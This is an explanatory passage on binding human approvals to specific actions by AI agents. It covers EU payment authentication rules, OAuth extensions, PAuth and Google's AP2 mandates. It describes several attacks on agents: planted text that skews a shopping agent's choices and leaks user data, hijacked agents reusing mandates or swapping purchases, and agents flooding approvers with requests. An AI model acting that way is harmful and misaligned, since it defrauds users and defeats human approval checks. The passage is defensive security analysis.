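European law already requires this kind of link for many online payments. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, as the EBA, the European Banking Authority, explains, the authentication for a remote electronic payment must link it to a specific amount and payee. Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, sets out the details. The bank or other payment provider must:

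- make the payer aware of the amount and the payee
- generate an authentication code specific to both
- accept only a code that corresponds to the original amount and payee.

Any change to the amount or payee invalidates the code, so a code issued to pay the plumber €100 can't authorize €1,000. The regulation doesn't prescribe a technology, but its introduction, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018), mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures as possible methods.

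The amount and payee are most of what matters in a payment, but approvals for other actions need to cover more details. In Kodathala and colleagues' example, an approval that covered only an email's main recipient and subject would leave out the hidden copy.

### Asking for one action through OAuth

An ordinary OAuth scope might let an agent make transfers without limiting their amount or recipient. OAuth Rich Authorization Requests, published as RFC 9396 in 2023, lets a program request permission for an action with specific details, such as a transfer of €100 to a particular plumber.

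The user may not be at the computer where the agent is running. OpenID's Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) lets a program ask an authorization server to contact the user on a separate device, usually a phone. If the user agrees, the program receives a token. Unlike token exchange, which passes on authority the user has already granted, CIBA asks for a new decision. Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge that CIBA combined with RFC 9396 already contained the basic idea of approving specific values on another channel. But OAuth tokens usually work repeatedly until they expire, so a bank would still have to make sure that one approval allowed only one payment.

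*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) objects that RFC 9396 requires a separate request for each call, so a job with ten calls could produce ten prompts. RFC 9396 also requires each call's values in advance. A user who says "pay a quarter of my credit card balance" hasn't given an amount, and the agent can't supply one until it looks up the balance.

### PAuth

Sharma and colleagues propose PAuth, in which the user approves a whole task and each service checks whether a call follows from it. In their example, a user asks to pay off a quarter of their Citi credit card balance from a Chase account, but only if the balance is above \$1,000.

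1. The user signs the text, and both banks receive it.
2. A language model at Chase translates the text into a short program. Ordinary software then works out which transfer Chase should expect, namely a quarter of the balance, to the Citi account, if the balance exceeds \$1,000.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns \$1,200 in an "envelope", a signed record of the value and the request that produced it.
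4. The agent asks Chase to pay \$300 and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, calculates 1,200 ÷ 4 = 300 and makes the payment.

If the agent asks for \$301 or names another recipient, the request doesn't match and Chase asks the user about that transfer. The agent can't alter the balance because it can't forge Citi's signature.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 calls that deviated from them, for example by changing an amount or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 calls and referred them to the user. All 100 tasks ran without prompting the user when they were worded in full detail, but 29 required a prompt when the wording was less precise.

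Once a service has the right rule, it can easily block a call that doesn't match. Translating the task into that rule is harder, and 100 correct translations are compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. Sharma and colleagues argue that a bad translation would almost always cause an unnecessary prompt instead of a wrong payment, because a wrong payment would require the faulty rule to match the agent's faulty call by coincidence. But the agent and the bank may use similar models, which could misread the same phrase in the same way. PAuth assumes that the task is unambiguous.

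When the user asks the agent to email "the third address in my contacts file", the mail service can't determine from the request which address the email should go to. PAuth lets the agent look up the address first and add it to the task, highlighted, for the user to confirm. If somebody has tampered with the file, the user has to spot the wrong address, much as they would with an ordinary approval prompt.

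PAuth also requires every service to run a language model and read the user's task, including parts that concern other companies. Sharma and colleagues accept this loss of privacy as unavoidable. The cost is small, averaging 0.2 to 3.8 cents per task depending on the model, but each service has to pay it.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, applies signed approvals to shopping. Its current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. The protocol uses two signed records called mandates. The Checkout Mandate shows the merchant what the user agreed to buy, and the Payment Mandate shows the companies handling the payment what the user agreed to pay.

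Suppose a user wants a pair of running shoes for €100. If the user is present, the agent fills a cart and the merchant signs a record of its contents and price. The Checkout Mandate and the Payment Mandate both include a hash of that record. The user reviews and approves both mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code without a language model. The provider of the user's payment credential checks the Payment Mandate, and the merchant checks that the Checkout Mandate matches the cart it signed. If the agent swaps the shoes for a €120 pair, the hashes no longer match and the merchant has to refuse.

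If the user will be away, they sign "open" mandates that set limits, such as any running shoes in their size for up to €100. These mandates contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows. When the agent finds suitable shoes, it signs the final mandates with its own key. The merchant and the credential provider check these final mandates against the user's limits.

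The specification lets the agent present an open mandate again only after the merchant or payment side has rejected the previous attempt. A hijacked agent could ignore this rule, so the companies that receive mandates also have to detect reuse. Version 0.2 doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another.

### Tests and adoption of AP2

Signed mandates protect a purchase from changes after the user signs, but not from manipulation beforehand. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) identified 48 threats to version 0.2 and rated eight of them high in at least one type of deployment. They demonstrated all eight on a system they had built, because they could find no complete public deployment to test. They conclude that valid signatures don't ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted.

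Earlier tests of version 0.1 had found a similar weakness. Aviv and colleagues describe one in which planted text changed how a shopping agent ranked products and led it to leak user data, even though the mandates were properly signed. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) explains that the protocol verifies the signed transaction but can't establish that the information behind it was trustworthy. For example, if a misleading product page leads the agent to choose a €100 pair of shoes over a €60 pair, the user sees an accurate €100 checkout and may well sign it. Another study found that agents could reuse mandates in version 0.1, and version 0.2 added defences against this.

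AP2 has strong industry backing but little confirmed use. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that develops login standards, announced that Google had contributed AP2 and Mastercard a related framework, Verifiable Intent. Representatives of Mastercard and Visa chair the group that is turning them into common specifications. EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, is developing a separate shared record of what a consumer authorized, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

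Merchants on Google's shopping services use the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), and the AP2 website recommends adding AP2 for purchases made while the user is away. Only 26 sites had adopted UCP by early September (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining UCP*). In November, Google's Gemini assistant began letting US users pay by card through Visa and Mastercard tokens (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*). Newsroom America lists the launch under AP2, but card tokens and spending caps can work without signed mandates, so the launch isn't clear evidence that AP2 was adopted.

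### Consent without understanding

A valid signature shows that the user's key signed a particular action. It shows that the user saw that action only if the display was accurate, and it can't show that they understood the consequences. In Hossain and colleagues' invoice example, an exact approval might correctly name `report.csv` and the auditor without revealing that the file contains raw invoice rows. Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend binding the approval to the exact action and also having the prompt repeat the user's original restriction, state the combined effect of the action and earlier steps, and link to the evidence for each claim.

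Approval fatigue also remains a problem. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, an agent that flooded the approver with requests succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against ASU, even though ASU limits such requests. The approver was simulated, so the rate with real people could be quite different.

Signatures could even leave a deceived user worse off, because AP2's designers intend mandates to serve as evidence in disputes. A merchant could produce a signed mandate for shoes that the user bought only because someone had manipulated the agent, and the user would have to explain why their own approval shouldn't count.

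### Approvals given in advance

An open mandate lets an agent work while its user is away, but it covers a range of purchases instead of one. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to book a holiday for under \$3,000. The user has approved a budget, but perhaps not a nonrefundable hotel booking. The Legal Context Protocol would record the terms the agent accepts and pause riskier choices until a person approves them. Tighter limits in the mandate would also help, but the agent would have to ask the user for approval more often.

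Circumstances can also change after the user signs. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) found that some attacks succeeded even when a stored approval matched the exact action and resource, because the surrounding context or the resource's contents had changed.

Open mandates are hard to reconcile with the European payment rule, which requires a code specific to the amount and the payee. The user signs an open mandate before anyone knows the exact amount or, perhaps, the payee. A bank might therefore have to ask the user to authenticate the final purchase, which would defeat the purpose of an agent that shops alone.

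### Thousands of actions

Nobody can carefully sign every action of a busy agent. With Hossain and colleagues' most effective prompt, a typical decision took 33 seconds. At that rate, a company would need more than 18 hours to approve 2,000 supplier payments.

The European rule allows one code for a batch of payments, specific to the total amount and all the payees. According to a question submitted to the EBA, a batch may contain thousands of account numbers. Software can include them all in one hash, so any later change would invalidate the approval. But the person who signs the batch can't realistically check each account, so a payment to a fraudulent account that was there from the start would go through with a valid signature.

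PAuth reduces the number of approvals for tasks with several steps, but it isn't designed for batches of this size. Its restricted programs have no loops, so the bank's model would have to write out each of the 2,000 payments individually. Only 26 of the 100 test tasks needed five or more calls.

Companies could require signatures only for rare, serious actions, such as paying a new supplier or deleting a production database. They would then need other limits, such as a shared spending cap, for all other actions.
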